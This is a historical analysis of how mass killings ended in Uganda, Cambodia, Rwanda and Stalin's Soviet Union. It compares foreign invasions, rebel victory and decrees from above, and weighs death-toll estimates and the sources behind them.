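The rebels' earlier failures are better evidence than any headcount that the neighbours' armies decided both wars. In September 1972 some 1,300 to 1,500 Ugandan rebels invaded from Tanzania with limited Tanzanian help, and Amin's army defeated them easily. Several of their commanders came back with the Tanzanian army in 1979 and won. In Cambodia, Eastern Zone units fought Pol Pot's troops alone in mid-1978 and lost, and some of the survivors entered Phnom Penh behind Vietnamese tanks the following January. Exiles from both countries supplied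 guides, local knowledge and a government to install afterwards, but their earlier defeats support Tufts University's coding of both cases as international defeats.

### Why the purges ended in defeat

Both cases follow the same sequence. A ruler who fears his own officers kills many of them, which weakens his army and drives trained men into exile. He then attacks a stronger neighbour, or fails to stop his troops from doing so. The neighbour concludes that it will not be safe while he remains in power, and removes him.

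The Ugandan army of 1978 fits the first part of this well. Lowman describes battalions that were hostile to one another, led by officers who distrusted each other and had spent years smuggling and extorting instead of training. Bernard Rwehururu, a Ugandan officer who wrote a memoir of the war, claimed that a team sent to Libya to buy bombs left the fuses in Benghazi. Units fought among themselves over who had started the war, and whole formations withdrew against orders.

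Tanzania began the war with fewer than 40,000 soldiers, hardly any of them near the border, and Amin had tanks and fighter jets, so Tanzania's advantage was not overwhelming at first. It became much stronger because Nyerere could mobilise the country, while Amin could not rely on the troops he already had. A Ugandan ruler with a united army might have held Kagera, or at least Kampala.

In Cambodia the purges mattered less to the military result. They wrecked the army on the border where Vietnam invaded and gave Vietnam experienced Cambodians with whom to form a government, but Vietnam was so much stronger that it would probably have beaten an intact Khmer Rouge army too. The war and the purges also intensified each other. The raids on Vietnam began a year before the assault on the Eastern Zone, and Vietnam's response to them helped provoke that assault.

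Tanzania and Vietnam each turned to regime change only after their own people had come under attack and lesser measures had failed to make the border safe. Amin had been killing Ugandans for more than seven years before Tanzania's army set out to overthrow him. Nyerere denounced Amin throughout, but after the failed invasion of 1972 he signed an agreement to keep Tanzanian forces away from the border and stop supporting Amin's opponents. Vietnam offered Pol Pot a ceasefire when he had already been killing Cambodians for almost three years.

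### What the invaders claimed and how other states responded

Vietnam and Tanzania justified their invasions with nearly the same argument, that two wars were going on at once. Vietnam told the United Nations (UN) that it had fought a border war in self-defence, while the Cambodian people, led by the Salvation Front, had overthrown Pol Pot in a separate war. Nyerere said that Tanzanians were fighting for their country's security and Ugandans for their freedom. Tanzanian diplomats said their country did not want an inch of Ugandan land, and avoided questions about where its troops were. Neither government relied mainly on a right to stop mass murder.

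The two-wars argument was weak in both cases, given the troop numbers. *The Ugandan–Tanzanian War*, a legal study of the conflict, finds that Tanzania's justifications were vague and wide-ranging and that its invasion went well beyond what self-defence allowed. The facts only partly support the invasion's later reputation as an early humanitarian intervention. In *The Uganda–Tanzania War, the Fall of Idi Amin*, Roberts (2014) used British diplomatic papers to trace how Nyerere tried to hide the invasion and later to justify it, because it broke the OAU's charter. He found that most African leaders quietly welcomed the result.

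Few of them had done much about Amin before that. *Ghosts of Kampala*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes African heads of state applauding him at the OAU summit in the summer of 1978. Uganda Airlines flew to Stansted, near London, until 4 March 1979, and its planes brought back the luxury goods that kept his inner circle loyal. The review credits only the presidents of Tanzania, Zambia and Botswana with caring enough to act. It also regrets that nobody refused to buy Ugandan coffee, but the United States did ban trade with Uganda in 1978.

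Vietnam met a much harsher response. In January 1979 thirteen of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on foreign forces to leave Cambodia, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. France's delegate argued that it would be dangerous to let foreign armies overthrow a government because it was detestable. In February China invaded northern Vietnam to punish it and withdrew about a month later.

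Alliances can explain the difference, but the severity of the crimes cannot, since Cambodia's dead probably outnumbered Uganda's several times over. Vietnam was a Soviet ally, so China, the United States and Cambodia's non-communist neighbours saw its victory as a Soviet gain. Roberts notes that the war in Uganda had no real Cold War dimension. Amin had also embarrassed so many governments that they found it convenient to overlook how he had been overthrown.

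### What followed in Cambodia

The mass killing stopped with the capture of Phnom Penh, but the Khmer Rouge survived as an armed movement. Pol Pot and his forces retreated towards Thailand, which let them shelter and regroup along the border. They got weapons from China, and food and recruits from refugee camps on the Thai side. Vietnamese troops repeatedly crossed the border during the 1980s to attack their bases. Vietnam kept an army of 150,000 or more in Cambodia for much of the decade and withdrew in September 1989. Pol Pot died in April 1998, and the last of his movement dissolved the following year.

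His government also kept Cambodia's seat at the UN. In September 1979 the General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to accept its delegates instead of those from the government that now ran the country. Sources disagree on how long it kept the seat, partly because the holder changed. From 1982 the seat belonged to a coalition of the Khmer Rouge and two non-communist groups that also opposed the Vietnamese. The Paris peace agreement of October 1991 assigned it to a Supreme National Council of all the Cambodian factions, including the government in Phnom Penh.

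The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia's UN seat alone for about three years after their defeat, then shared it for roughly another decade, first as part of a coalition and then as part of a council. According to Tufts University, they held the seat until 1993, when UN-run elections produced a new government, but this is correct only if sharing the seat counts as holding it.

Foreign states could therefore prolong an atrocity regime as well as end one. Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge from power, but Vietnam's enemies helped them remain a military force for years. Libya tried to prolong Amin's regime and failed.

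### What followed in Uganda

Chaos followed Tanzania's victory. Lowman calls the accompanying looting the most systematic since Uganda's independence. His interviewees remembered the Tanzanians as disciplined and blamed the looting on Amin's fleeing soldiers and local civilians, although Tanzanian troops had destroyed Mutukula, killed civilians there, and dynamited much of Masaka and Mbarara. Civilians also acquired huge numbers of guns from abandoned barracks and through careless distribution.

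Anyone associated with Amin became a target for revenge. Tufts University reports that young Acholi men in Gulu massacred more than a hundred members of ethnic groups from West Nile, Amin's home region in the north-west. Many soldiers in the new Ugandan army were Acholi or Langi, and West Nile's inhabitants expected them to retaliate for what Amin's men had done. The soldiers did retaliate, with killings and looting. Lowman cites an estimate that 80 per cent of the region's population fled to Sudan and the Congo over the next two years.

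Two presidents took and lost office in little more than a year, and Obote then won the disputed election of December 1980. Yoweri Museveni, who had led one of the exile groups against Amin, refused to accept the result and began a guerrilla war early in 1981. His National Resistance Army based itself in Luweero, a district north of Kampala. Obote's soldiers were poorly trained and often killed civilians because of their ethnic group, which the soldiers treated as proof of political loyalty. The rebels sometimes wore government uniforms when they killed civilians, so that the army would be blamed.

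In May 1982 Obote ordered his troops to stop harassing and robbing civilians, but he did not control them well enough to enforce the order. In January 1983 his government launched a much larger offensive, in which soldiers ransacked farms and settlements across the Luweero area. Tufts University considers this the worst violence of his second presidency. Estimates of the death toll span the same range as those for Amin's rule, but the killing was steadier than under Amin, when it rose and fell with the threats he perceived.

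The killing ended with the ruler's overthrow in Cambodia but not in Uganda, probably in part because of what the invaders did next. Vietnam kept a large army in Cambodia for a decade and built a government that depended on it. The war had badly damaged Tanzania's economy, and most of its troops had gone home by 1981. They left Uganda with rival armed groups, a collapsed police force and a national army whose members wanted revenge. Vietnam's occupation did not bring Cambodia good government or peace, but it prevented any Cambodian faction from taking control of the state and using it against the others.

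### Would either regime have fallen from within?

Some Cambodians resisted the Khmer Rouge. Cham Muslims in villages along the Mekong rebelled in 1975, armed mostly with swords and knives, and the army crushed them. The Eastern Zone had a far better chance because it had its own troops, officers and administration. It failed partly because Pol Pot had already summoned many of its commanders to meetings and arrested them. So Phim, the zone's leader, wasted the remaining time trying to reach Pol Pot. Those who fought lasted a few months before they had to seek Vietnamese protection.

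After that, no region had both the troops and the independence to try again. By then the purge had reached the central government, and in November 1978 Pol Pot had his deputy prime minister, Vorn Vet, arrested. Frightened colleagues might eventually have killed Pol Pot to save themselves, but nobody has shown that they were planning to. The regime was also destroying the population it depended on. Kiernan estimates that its policies killed about a fifth of all Cambodians in less than four years, but this had not weakened Pol Pot's control by the time the Vietnamese arrived.

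Amin was in more danger from his own side. Soldiers had mutinied in 1974, and someone had tried to assassinate him in 1976. In 1977 a group of officials and police officers made contact with exiles, but one of them approached Kassim Obura, a police commander from the same ethnic group. Obura had the plotters arrested, and a firing squad shot twelve men in public in Kampala that September. Senior officers reportedly asked Amin to step down in 1978, and others at the front discussed a coup during the war. On 1 March 1979, with the Tanzanians already in Masaka, a rising at the Tororo barracks near the Kenyan border lasted a day.

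All of these attempts failed, and Lowman argues that Amin's fall was far from inevitable. He thinks that without the war the regime might have struggled on for years, as Mobutu Sese Seko's did in neighbouring Zaire. He finds little sign that the threats of 1978 were more dangerous than those Amin had already survived. French troops removed Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Empire, a few months after Amin fell, but Lowman doubts that any outside power would have done the same in Uganda had there been no war.

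Lowman's case is persuasive about revolt and exile invasion, but less so about a coup. He himself writes that Amin was losing control of the army, and that Amin's disputes with Adrisi and Ali were still unresolved when the war came. He concedes that such a struggle might eventually have removed Amin. But it would most likely have brought to power another officer from the army that had done much of the killing. Adrisi had spoken out against murder without trial and had freed prisoners, but he had also publicly threatened civilians after the attempt on Amin's life in 1976.

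## Rwanda: a rebel army wins while the killing goes on

Some of the soldiers who would end the Rwandan genocide were also trained in the war that followed Amin's fall in Uganda. Leaders of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a movement dominated by Tutsi who had grown up in exile, had fought alongside Museveni, as The New York Review of Books recounts in a review of Judi Rever's *In Praise of Blood*. In October 1990 the RPF invaded Rwanda from Uganda to overthrow its government. Hutu, the country's large majority, had controlled the government since a revolution in 1959 ended Tutsi rule.

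The 1993 peace agreement, the Arusha Accords, would have reduced the power of Hutu extremists in the government. According to *Rwanda*, Human Rights Watch's summary of the year's events, the extremists spent months planning to derail the agreement by wiping out the Tutsi. The Accords also let the RPF keep 600 soldiers in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, but Human Rights Watch found that the RPF secretly brought in several hundred more.

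### April to July 1994

The killing began after President Habyarimana's plane crashed on 6 April. The RPF warned that it would go back to war unless the massacres stopped. On 9 April it proposed a joint operation to stop them, with 300 soldiers each from the RPF, the Rwandan army and UNAMIR, the UN peacekeeping force. The Rwandan army refused the next day, and UNAMIR would not take part either. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Rwandan Patriotic Front*, an RPF column reached Kigali on the afternoon of 11 April, and by the next day its leaders believed they could defeat the Rwandan army completely.

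Outside the capital the genocide spread unevenly. The prefects, or governors, of Butare in the south and Gitarama in the centre toured their regions with many of their mayors, facing down crowds and arresting attackers. Human Rights Watch reports that relatively few Tutsi died there until the government decided in mid-April to extend the killing. By its count, about 140,000 Tutsi lived in Butare and tens of thousands more had fled there. Soldiers began the worst of the slaughter there on 20 April, according to its *This Is an Extermination*.

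The UN Security Council reduced its peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, in late April. On 17 May it authorised a new force of 5,500, which was slow to arrive. Meanwhile the RPF advanced down the eastern border and then turned west, taking the church centre of Kabgayi, in Gitarama, in early June. Late that month France sent troops in Operation Turquoise and set up a protected zone in the south-west. The RPF captured Kigali on 4 July. *RPF Troops Poised to Grasp Hollow Victory in Rwanda* (McGreal, 1994), written from across the border in Zaire, reports that the last members of the government fled ten days later to Cyangugu, inside the French zone.

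### Rescue or exhaustion

Where Tutsi were still alive, the RPF's arrival stopped attacks that were under way or about to start. At Rukara church in the east, soldiers and militiamen were close to a final assault when they heard the fighting approach. The soldiers fled, and the militiamen threw their last stones and spears at the church and ran. At Kabgayi, where more than 20,000 Tutsi had gathered, the militiamen waiting for the signal to attack also fled. Human Rights Watch credits the RPF with saving tens of thousands of people.

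By then, however, most Tutsi were dead. Most of the killing took place between the second week of April and the third week of May, and the RPF did not take the centre and south until June and July. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* estimates that Butare lost about 75 per cent of its Tutsi, even though the killing started there two weeks later than elsewhere.

The national share was similar. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, estimated it from the number of Tutsi before the genocide. The 1991 census recorded 8.4 per cent of Rwandans as Tutsi, but local records from 1987 gave 10.6 per cent, partly because some Tutsi had passed as Hutu in the census to avoid discrimination. At the higher share, and with population growth of 2.5 per cent a year, there would have been about 812,000 Tutsi in July 1994 without the genocide. Subtracting 150,000 to 250,000 survivors leaves 562,000 to 662,000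 dead, or 70 to 80 per cent of the Tutsi.

*Testing the Double-Genocide Thesis for Central and Southern Rwanda* (Verwimp 2003) tested whether the RPF's arrival saved lives. Verwimp tried to trace 352 farm households that researchers had interviewed before the genocide, and found information on 340. The households lived in three prefectures, which the RPF reached at very different times.

| Prefecture | Average time from 6 April until the RPF arrived | Tutsi killed | Hutu killed |
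|---|---|---|---|
| Gitarama | 65 days | 45.1% | 4.4% |
| Kibuye | 105 days | 47.8% | 1.6% |
| Gikongoro | 215 days | 89.2% | 0.6% |

Verwimp calculates that, across the survey sites, each month of delay in the RPF's arrival raised a Tutsi's risk of violent death by two percentage points and lowered a Hutu's by one. The two-point figure appears to measure the difference between the two groups, which would put the net increase for Tutsi nearer one point.

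The sample includes only about 150 Tutsi, 28 of them in Gikongoro. Early rescue was one reason so many survived in Gitarama, but officials there had also delayed the killing, and the crowd at Kabgayi was large enough to discourage an open assault. Kibuye seems to contradict the pattern, because the share of Tutsi killed there was almost the same as in Gitarama even though the RPF arrived 40 days later. But *Death and survival during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda* (Verwimp 2004), a much larger study, used records of 59,050 victims in Kibuye, and Verpoorten cites it for a survival rate below 25 per cent, which fits the pattern much better.

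The RPF's arrival cannot have ended the killing in Gikongoro, because it reached the survey sites there in November on average. French troops arrived around the end of June, but by then most of the prefecture's Tutsi were almost certainly dead.

The killers had therefore largely finished in Gikongoro and much of Butare. Elsewhere they kept attacking Tutsi, or preparing to, until the RPF drove them off. Nothing suggests that the government was about to stop on its own. In Conley and Hazlett's terms, the genocide ended by defeat but had come close to ending as planned.

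The political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam question this account. In Pacific Standard's *What Really Happened in Rwanda?* they say they began their research believing that the RPF had stopped the genocide, but later decided that the conventional wisdom was only partly correct. They came to think that Hutu and Tutsi had both been attackers and victims, and that many people had used the violence to settle personal scores. They put the number of Tutsi dead at about 200,000. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, says that figure comes from subtracting 300,000 survivors from an assumed population of 506,000 Tutsi, a population figure she considers unreliable. If Davenport and Stam were right, more than half of the Tutsi would have survived, and the killers would have been much further from finishing when they lost.

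The Rwandan government's official toll, by contrast, is too high. It counts 1,070,014 victims, including more than a million Tutsi, but Verpoorten's estimate of the entire Tutsi population is well below that. Luc Reydams argues that the official figure is roughly double the true number of victims.

### What peacekeepers could have done

UNAMIR was already in Rwanda when the genocide began, but it had no mandate to defeat the people responsible. In its proposal of 9 April, the RPF assumed that 900 soldiers would be enough to stop the killing, since the Presidential Guard was then doing most of it. Nobody tested that estimate. Human Rights Watch's *Leave None To Tell The Story*, by the historian Alison Des Forges, faults France, the United States, Belgium and the UN for withdrawing troops who could have saved lives.

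The RPF also opposed a new UN force. On 30 April two of its officials declared that "the genocide is almost completed" and that the movement would not cooperate with the force under any circumstances. At the time about 30,000 people were gathered at sites in Kigali, in addition to those at Kabgayi and another 10,000 at Nyarushishi. One member of the RPF's political bureau later claimed that its leaders really believed only "pockets" of Tutsi remained. Human Rights Watch rejects this, arguing that the leaders must have known about the survivors and feared that UN troops, perhaps under French influence, would obstruct their victory.

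The same priority shaped the RPF's campaign. It kept up pressure on the north-west, home to many of the government's officers but few Tutsi, to pin down troops there while it advanced through weaker areas. Military experts praised the strategy, but it was not the best plan for rescuing Tutsi. The RPF's objections to the UN force also made the United States and other countries more reluctant to support it. Human Rights Watch considers it impossible to judge how many lives a faster deployment would have saved.

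French troops separated the two armies without defeating either. They kept the RPF out of Gikongoro, and Verwimp attributes the low number of Hutu deaths there to the absence of battles. The French zone also gave the fleeing government a refuge on the border with Zaire.

A stronger UN force could have guarded the churches and stadiums where Tutsi had gathered, and would probably have saved many of them. But RPF soldiers took people from Kigali's Amahoro stadium even while UNAMIR was protecting it, and those people were never seen again. A stronger force would also have left the organisers of the genocide in power unless it had orders to overthrow the government. None of the three interventions the SSRC considered decisive was a peacekeeping mission.

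### An army formed in exile

The RPF had some claim to be an internal revolt. Its chairman, Colonel Alexis Kanyarengwe, was a Hutu who had joined in exile. From 1993 the RPF set up cells across Rwanda that were supposed to include both Hutu and Tutsi, and by 1994 it had a headquarters at Mulindi, in the north, and soldiers in the capital. Young Hutu joined too, some under heavy pressure once the genocide had begun.

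Few of the RPF's leaders had lived in Rwanda as adults. While they were in Uganda, the Rwandan government could not arrest them or break up their units. Human Rights Watch (2014) describes the RPF of 1994 as a rebel group based in Uganda. The exiles who entered Phnom Penh and Kampala in 1979 relied on a neighbour's army to do most of the fighting. The RPF did most of its own fighting, but it had needed a neighbour's territory to form an army.

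People inside Rwanda who opposed the killing had no such base. Butare's prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, could at first rely on the local police commander and all but one of his mayors. He faced army officers, militias and armed groups coming in from other prefectures, and he delayed the massacres by about two weeks. Tutsi who gathered for safety could be easier to kill. In Mabanza, a commune in Kibuye, Verwimp found that people were more likely to survive if Tutsi from their area had not gathered at the Kibuye football stadium.

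Tufts University classifies the RPF as domestic rebels, which fits its members' nationality but does not show how much their victory depended on land the regime did not control.

The government also did much to cause its own defeat. The RPF returned to war because of the massacres, and the extremists destroyed a peace agreement that would have left them with a share of power. The RPF's part in starting the genocide is disputed. Kuperman (2003), in *Explaining the Ultimate Escalation in Rwanda*, argues that the Tutsi rebels provoked a retaliatory genocide. Human Rights Watch puts more weight on the extremists' planning, though it also found that RPF leaders knew about the preparations before April.

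### Killings by the RPF

As it took over the country, the RPF killed civilians too, nearly all of them Hutu. In several places its soldiers called people to meetings, sometimes with promises of food or transport, and then opened fire. On 19 June they shot into a crowd of hundreds in Mukingi, a commune in Gitarama, and killed others with hammers and hoes. They also executed local leaders and people whom survivors had accused of taking part in the genocide. Human Rights Watch concludes that the army was so disciplined that its commanders must at least have tolerated these killings.

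The first estimate of how many people the RPF had killed came from Robert Gersony, whom the UN refugee agency had sent to find ways of bringing refugees home. His team visited 91 sites in August and early September and held about 300 interviews and group discussions. He reportedly put the number at 25,000 to 45,000 between April and August. UN officials told him not to write a report, partly to protect the new government and partly to spare the UN further embarrassment.

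Human Rights Watch put the minimum at 25,000 to 30,000 but acknowledged that it had too little data to confirm or revise Gersony's range. Seth Sendashonga, a former RPF interior minister, estimated about 60,000 deaths by August 1995. Some critics of the RPF claim that it killed hundreds of thousands in 1994 alone, which Human Rights Watch considers less likely.

Verwimp's survey did not cover several of the worst-affected areas, but his data show that Hutu and Tutsi were killed in different patterns. The RPF was responsible for 21 of the 43 violent deaths he recorded among Hutu, and those 21 people were 1.3 per cent of the Hutu in his sample. In 15 of 27 Tutsi households, at least two members died on the same day and in the same place, compared with 5 of 304 Hutu households. This supports Human Rights Watch's view that the RPF's killings were serious crimes but not comparable to the genocide.

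The killings fell sharply after late September. Kofi Annan, then a senior UN official, and American diplomats had privately told the new government that the killings must stop, which strengthened ministers who already wanted to end them. The government needed these officials' support. This gave them leverage, but it also made them avoid public criticism, which they feared would weaken the government.

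### The war in Zaire

The defeated army and militias fled to Zaire among a huge number of Hutu refugees. Like the Khmer Rouge in Thailand, they regrouped in border camps and raided Rwanda. Unlike Vietnam, Rwanda's new government overthrew the government that sheltered its enemies. In 1996 it sent troops into Zaire alongside rebels led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila. The troops and rebels attacked the camps first, then pursued refugees across the country, killing them and blocking humanitarian aid. In May 1997 Kabila replaced Mobutu as president.

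Counts of the dead differ widely. Drawing on a UN investigation, Tufts University puts the number killed between July 1996 and July 1998 at 30,178. The investigation recorded killings by all sides but left out any it could not corroborate. For 1997 alone, the conflict database UCDP gives a best estimate of 4,160 deaths, while ACLED, another conflict database, records 25,573. Tufts attributes most of the deaths in the war to Kabila's rebels and the Rwandan army targeting Hutu refugees.

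Deaths from hunger and disease are even harder to count. Verpoorten's "guestimate" is 542,000 Hutu deaths from all conflict-related causes in the 1990s, including deaths in the camps and in Zaire. Under other plausible assumptions about migration, population growth and the Tutsi toll, her estimate ranges from 212,000 to 1.3 million. Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, include the Rwandan genocide among the disasters whose best-known death tolls come from this kind of ad hoc subtraction of population totals.

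Tufts codes the killing in Zaire as ending "as planned" because the main perpetrators won the war. Fighting resumed in 1998, and Tufts treats the killings that followed as a separate case.

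## Stalin's terror: halted by decree, then by his death

Stalin called off the Great Terror himself in November 1938, after sixteen months of mass arrests and executions, and ruled for more than fourteen years afterwards. Within weeks of his death on 5 March 1953, the men who had carried out his orders began emptying the labour camps, and they never returned to terror on his scale. No foreign or rebel army stopped the killing in either case.

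### Quotas and three-man tribunals

The terror reached the Communist elite first. Gregory's *The Great Terror* reports that 848 of the 1,966 delegates to the party congress of 1934 were executed. The mass operations that began in the summer of 1937 killed far more people, most of them ordinary citizens.

Jansen and Petrov (2002), in *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, reconstruct these operations through the career of Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. In early July 1937 Stalin gave regional officials five days to report how many former kulaks and criminals they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Kulaks were peasants whom the state had classed as rich and driven off their land. On 31 July the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved Yezhov's Order No. 00447. It set quotas for 64 regions and republics and for the labour camps, totalling 75,950 people to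 be shot and 193,000 to be sent to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The targets also included priests, members of banned parties and veterans of the armies that had fought the Bolsheviks. The operation was supposed to last four months.

Local NKVD officers took names from their card files, arrested the suspects and usually tortured them until they confessed and named others. Each case then went to a *troika*, a tribunal of the regional NKVD chief, the local party secretary and the state prosecutor. The troika passed sentence based on a short indictment, and NKVD officers carried out the executions in secret. In Western Siberia the regional chief told his men to find burial places in advance and cut the turf so they could lay it back over the graves.

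Regions needed permission to exceed their quotas, but Yezhov encouraged them to ask for it. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions. By 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the provincial NKVD chief wrote to ask Moscow to approve the last 50.

Separate "national operations" targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities whom Stalin suspected of loyalty to hostile neighbouring states. These operations had no quotas. Regional officials sent lists of prisoners to Moscow for confirmation, and the lists arrived faster than the NKVD could process them. In the Polish operation, more than 111,000 of the almost 144,000 people arrested were sentenced to death.

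Jansen and Petrov count 386,798 death sentences under Order 00447 and 247,157 in the national operations, about 634,000 in total. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to Order 00447 alone, but that is probably the total for the whole Terror. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk estimates that 700,000 of the 1.6 million people arrested were shot, and adds in *Terror and Impending War* that an unknown number died under torture. The French historian Nicolas Werth has given higher figures. *La Grande Terreur*, Ducoulombier's 2009 review of Werth's book, puts executions at 750,000, while The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* quotes Werth as saying 800,000. The recorded sentences support the lower end of this range.

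### The order of November 1938

The Politburo set an end date for the operations from the start and kept postponing it. A decision of 31 January 1938, published by the Bukovsky Archive (2017), told the troikas in most regions to finish by 15 February. The same day the Politburo allotted other regions 57,200 more victims, 48,000 of them to be shot, and gave them until March or April. Between February and August it approved almost 90,000 more. Khlevniuk argues that the operations could in theory have continued until the police ran out of people to arrest, since each interrogation produced new names. They stopped because Stalin controlled both the police and the party and could end them whenever he wanted.

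In September 1938 the Politburo gave new troikas two months to clear the backlog of national cases. In October it appointed a commission to draft new rules on arrests. Yezhov chaired it, and its members included Lavrenty Beria, the Georgian party leader whom Stalin had recently made Yezhov's deputy. On 15 November the troikas were ordered to stop hearing cases. Two days later a resolution abolished them, ended the mass operations and put arrests under the prosecutors' supervision. Gregory calculates in *Russia's re-Stalinization* that the NKVD had been executing an average of 1,400 people a day.

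The resolution approved of what the operations had achieved. It blamed their "gross inadequacies and distortions" on enemies who had infiltrated the NKVD and the courts, and said the country had not yet been fully purged of spies and saboteurs. Yezhov resigned within a week, and Beria succeeded him on 25 November. Yezhov was shot in February 1940.

Local police chiefs generally obeyed, though not all understood at once that the policy had changed. In Crimea the NKVD shot 770 people on 28 and 29 November. The regional chief, who had taken part in most of those executions, was arrested in December for continuing the operations.

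Khlevniuk finds that only a tiny number of ordinary prisoners were released after the decree, mostly people arrested in the second half of 1938. The police went on arresting, torturing and executing people until Stalin's death, but never again in such numbers as before the decree. According to Eesti.ca's summary of their argument, the historians Gennady Bordyugov and Mark Yunge say that the decree regularised the terror and made it a permanent part of Soviet life.

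### Why Stalin stopped

The simplest explanation is that Stalin thought the operations had largely achieved their purpose. Khlevniuk believes Stalin was trying to destroy a "fifth column", people who might side with an invader when war came. By the autumn of 1938 the NKVD had killed or imprisoned more than a million people on those grounds. Jansen and Petrov conclude that the operations ended as they had begun, on Stalin's initiative and according to plan. That would make this an ending "as planned" in Conley and Hazlett's sense, although their dataset begins in 1945. But this explanation fits poorly with the resolution, which called the purge unfinished, and with the danger of war, which had grown since the Munich agreement that September. Stalin probably always believed he had enemies left, but he may have decided that he no longer needed mass operations to find them.

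Another explanation is that the Terror was doing too much damage. So many managers had been arrested that discipline at work suffered, and engineers were afraid to propose changes in case they were accused of sabotage. Industrial growth slowed. The army lost so many commanders that it had to take back some whom the NKVD had arrested but not yet shot. In July and August 1938 Soviet troops beat the Japanese at Lake Khasan, near the Korean border, but performed poorly. Khlevniuk thinks Stalin must have known about the damage, but found no sign that Stalin ever questioned the need for the Terror, even in private. Stalin blamed the army's performance at Lake Khasan on treason, and the commander there, Marshal Vasily Bliukher, died in prison after torture.

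Some evidence suggests that Stalin had come to distrust the NKVD. During 1938 Yezhov moved police officers into regional party posts and into the water transport ministry, which he also ran. He collected compromising material on senior politicians, including Beria, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, and did not always tell Stalin about it. In June the NKVD chief in the Far East, Genrikh Liushkov, defected to the Japanese. Jansen and Petrov describe how Stalin weakened Yezhov step by step from the spring of 1938.

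Yet Stalin still controlled the NKVD. He had approved its officers' promotions, and Beria replaced Yezhov's men with little difficulty. Distrust of the police explains Yezhov's fall better than it explains the end of the mass operations. After Stalin replaced the previous NKVD chief, Genrikh Yagoda, with Yezhov in 1936, the killing increased enormously. He could also have replaced Yezhov and kept the troikas.

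The opened archives have established that Stalin was responsible for the terror. Between January 1937 and August 1938 he received about 15,000 special reports from the NKVD, and over those two years Yezhov visited his office almost 290 times. The lists of people whose convictions Stalin had personally approved became available to researchers only in the early 2000s, according to Rachinsky's *"The Lists" of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*.

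Stalin's reasons for stopping are much less certain. His papers in the Presidential Archive were still closed when Jansen and Petrov were writing. Much of what is known about Yezhov's last months comes from arrested policemen, who were trying to save themselves and so had every reason to tell Beria's interrogators what they wanted to hear. The halt came after a series of deadlines and a final two-month extension, and this timing best fits the explanation that Stalin considered the campaign largely complete. The damage to industry and the army may have made him less willing to extend it again.

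### The amnesty of 1953

Stalin's colleagues divided up the main offices as soon as he died. Malenkov became head of the government. Beria became his first deputy and took charge of a new ministry that combined the ordinary and secret police. According to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*, within about a week Beria closed the main political cases then in progress. One was the Doctors' Plot, in which Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, were accused of murdering Soviet leaders. Another was the Mingrelian affair, which had targeted officials in Georgia from Beria's own ethnic group.

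Beria then turned to the Gulag, the administration that ran the labour camps. The camp population had changed little for several years. A ministry memo from July 1951 implies a total of about 2.4 million prisoners. According to Studio VID's *How it was* (2001), a Russian television programme, Beria reported in March 1953 that camps and colonies held more than 2.5 million people, of whom 590,000 had sentences of up to five years. Gulag History's *Death of Stalin* gives a peak of more than three million, which is hard to reconcile with Beria's figure. The camp totals exclude the special settlements, remote places in Siberia and Central Asia where the state had exiled hundreds of thousands of families for life.

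The amnesty of 27 March freed everyone serving up to five years. According to von Geldern's *Prisoners Return*, it also covered people convicted of economic and military crimes, whatever their sentence, as well as pregnant women, mothers of young children, minors, older prisoners and the incurably ill. It halved the sentences of other non-political prisoners. Lazar Sherishevskiy recalled in an interview that political prisoners qualified if their terms were under five years, but most had much longer terms and stayed in the camps. About 1.5 million people, roughly 60 per cent of all prisoners, left over the next three months, so about a million would have remained.

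Three weeks was too little time to plan a release on this scale, and Tikhonov argues that Beria's ministry already had a plan. In 1949 officials had proposed moving prisoners in one northern region from the camps into exile after five years. In 1951 a deputy minister, Stepan Mamulov, wanted to do the same with 1.8 million prisoners across the country, which would have saved the state eight billion roubles a year. The head of the Gulag objected that this would disrupt major construction projects and require changes to the criminal code, and the ministry rejected Mamulov's proposal.

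Tikhonov compares the crimes covered by Mamulov's plan with those covered by the amnesty and finds nearly identical proportions. Theft of public property, for instance, accounted for 35 per cent of one group and 33 per cent of the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many non-political prisoners were in the camps for theft that any plan to release most of them would have produced similar proportions. The plans also differed in an important way, since Mamulov wanted to keep the prisoners working in exile and the amnesty let them go.

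Stalin's death gave Beria the opportunity to release prisoners. The ministry had been unable to carry out even the limited proposal of 1949 while Stalin was alive, and a much larger release went through three weeks after he died. The earlier plans help explain how Beria could act so quickly, but Tikhonov goes too far in calling the death merely an excuse for a reform that the ministry had wanted for years.

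Von Geldern points out that Russian rulers had traditionally granted amnesties after a tsar's death or a war. The 1953 amnesty differed in that new arrests did not refill the camps.

### The camp risings

Excluding most political prisoners from the amnesty caused unrest almost immediately. Prisoners went on strike at Norilsk, in the Siberian Arctic, in May 1953, and at Vorkuta, in the far north of European Russia, in July. Troops opened fire and broke both strikes by early August. At Kengir, in Kazakhstan, prisoners took over their camp in May 1954 and held it for forty days until soldiers retook it with tanks.

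Gulag History credits these risings with contributing to the decision to shrink the camps further. But the government had announced the largest release two months before the Norilsk strike, so the risings cannot have caused it. This order of events suggests that the change in policy helped cause the risings. Stalin's death had given prisoners hope of release, and those passed over in the release could see that the government was willing to let people go.

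The risings probably did more to hasten the release of political prisoners in the following years. They showed that holding these prisoners would require repeated use of troops, in camps that supplied the country with coal and metals. But the new leaders were already moving toward releasing them for other reasons, so the effect of the risings is hard to isolate. None of the risings threatened the government's hold on power.

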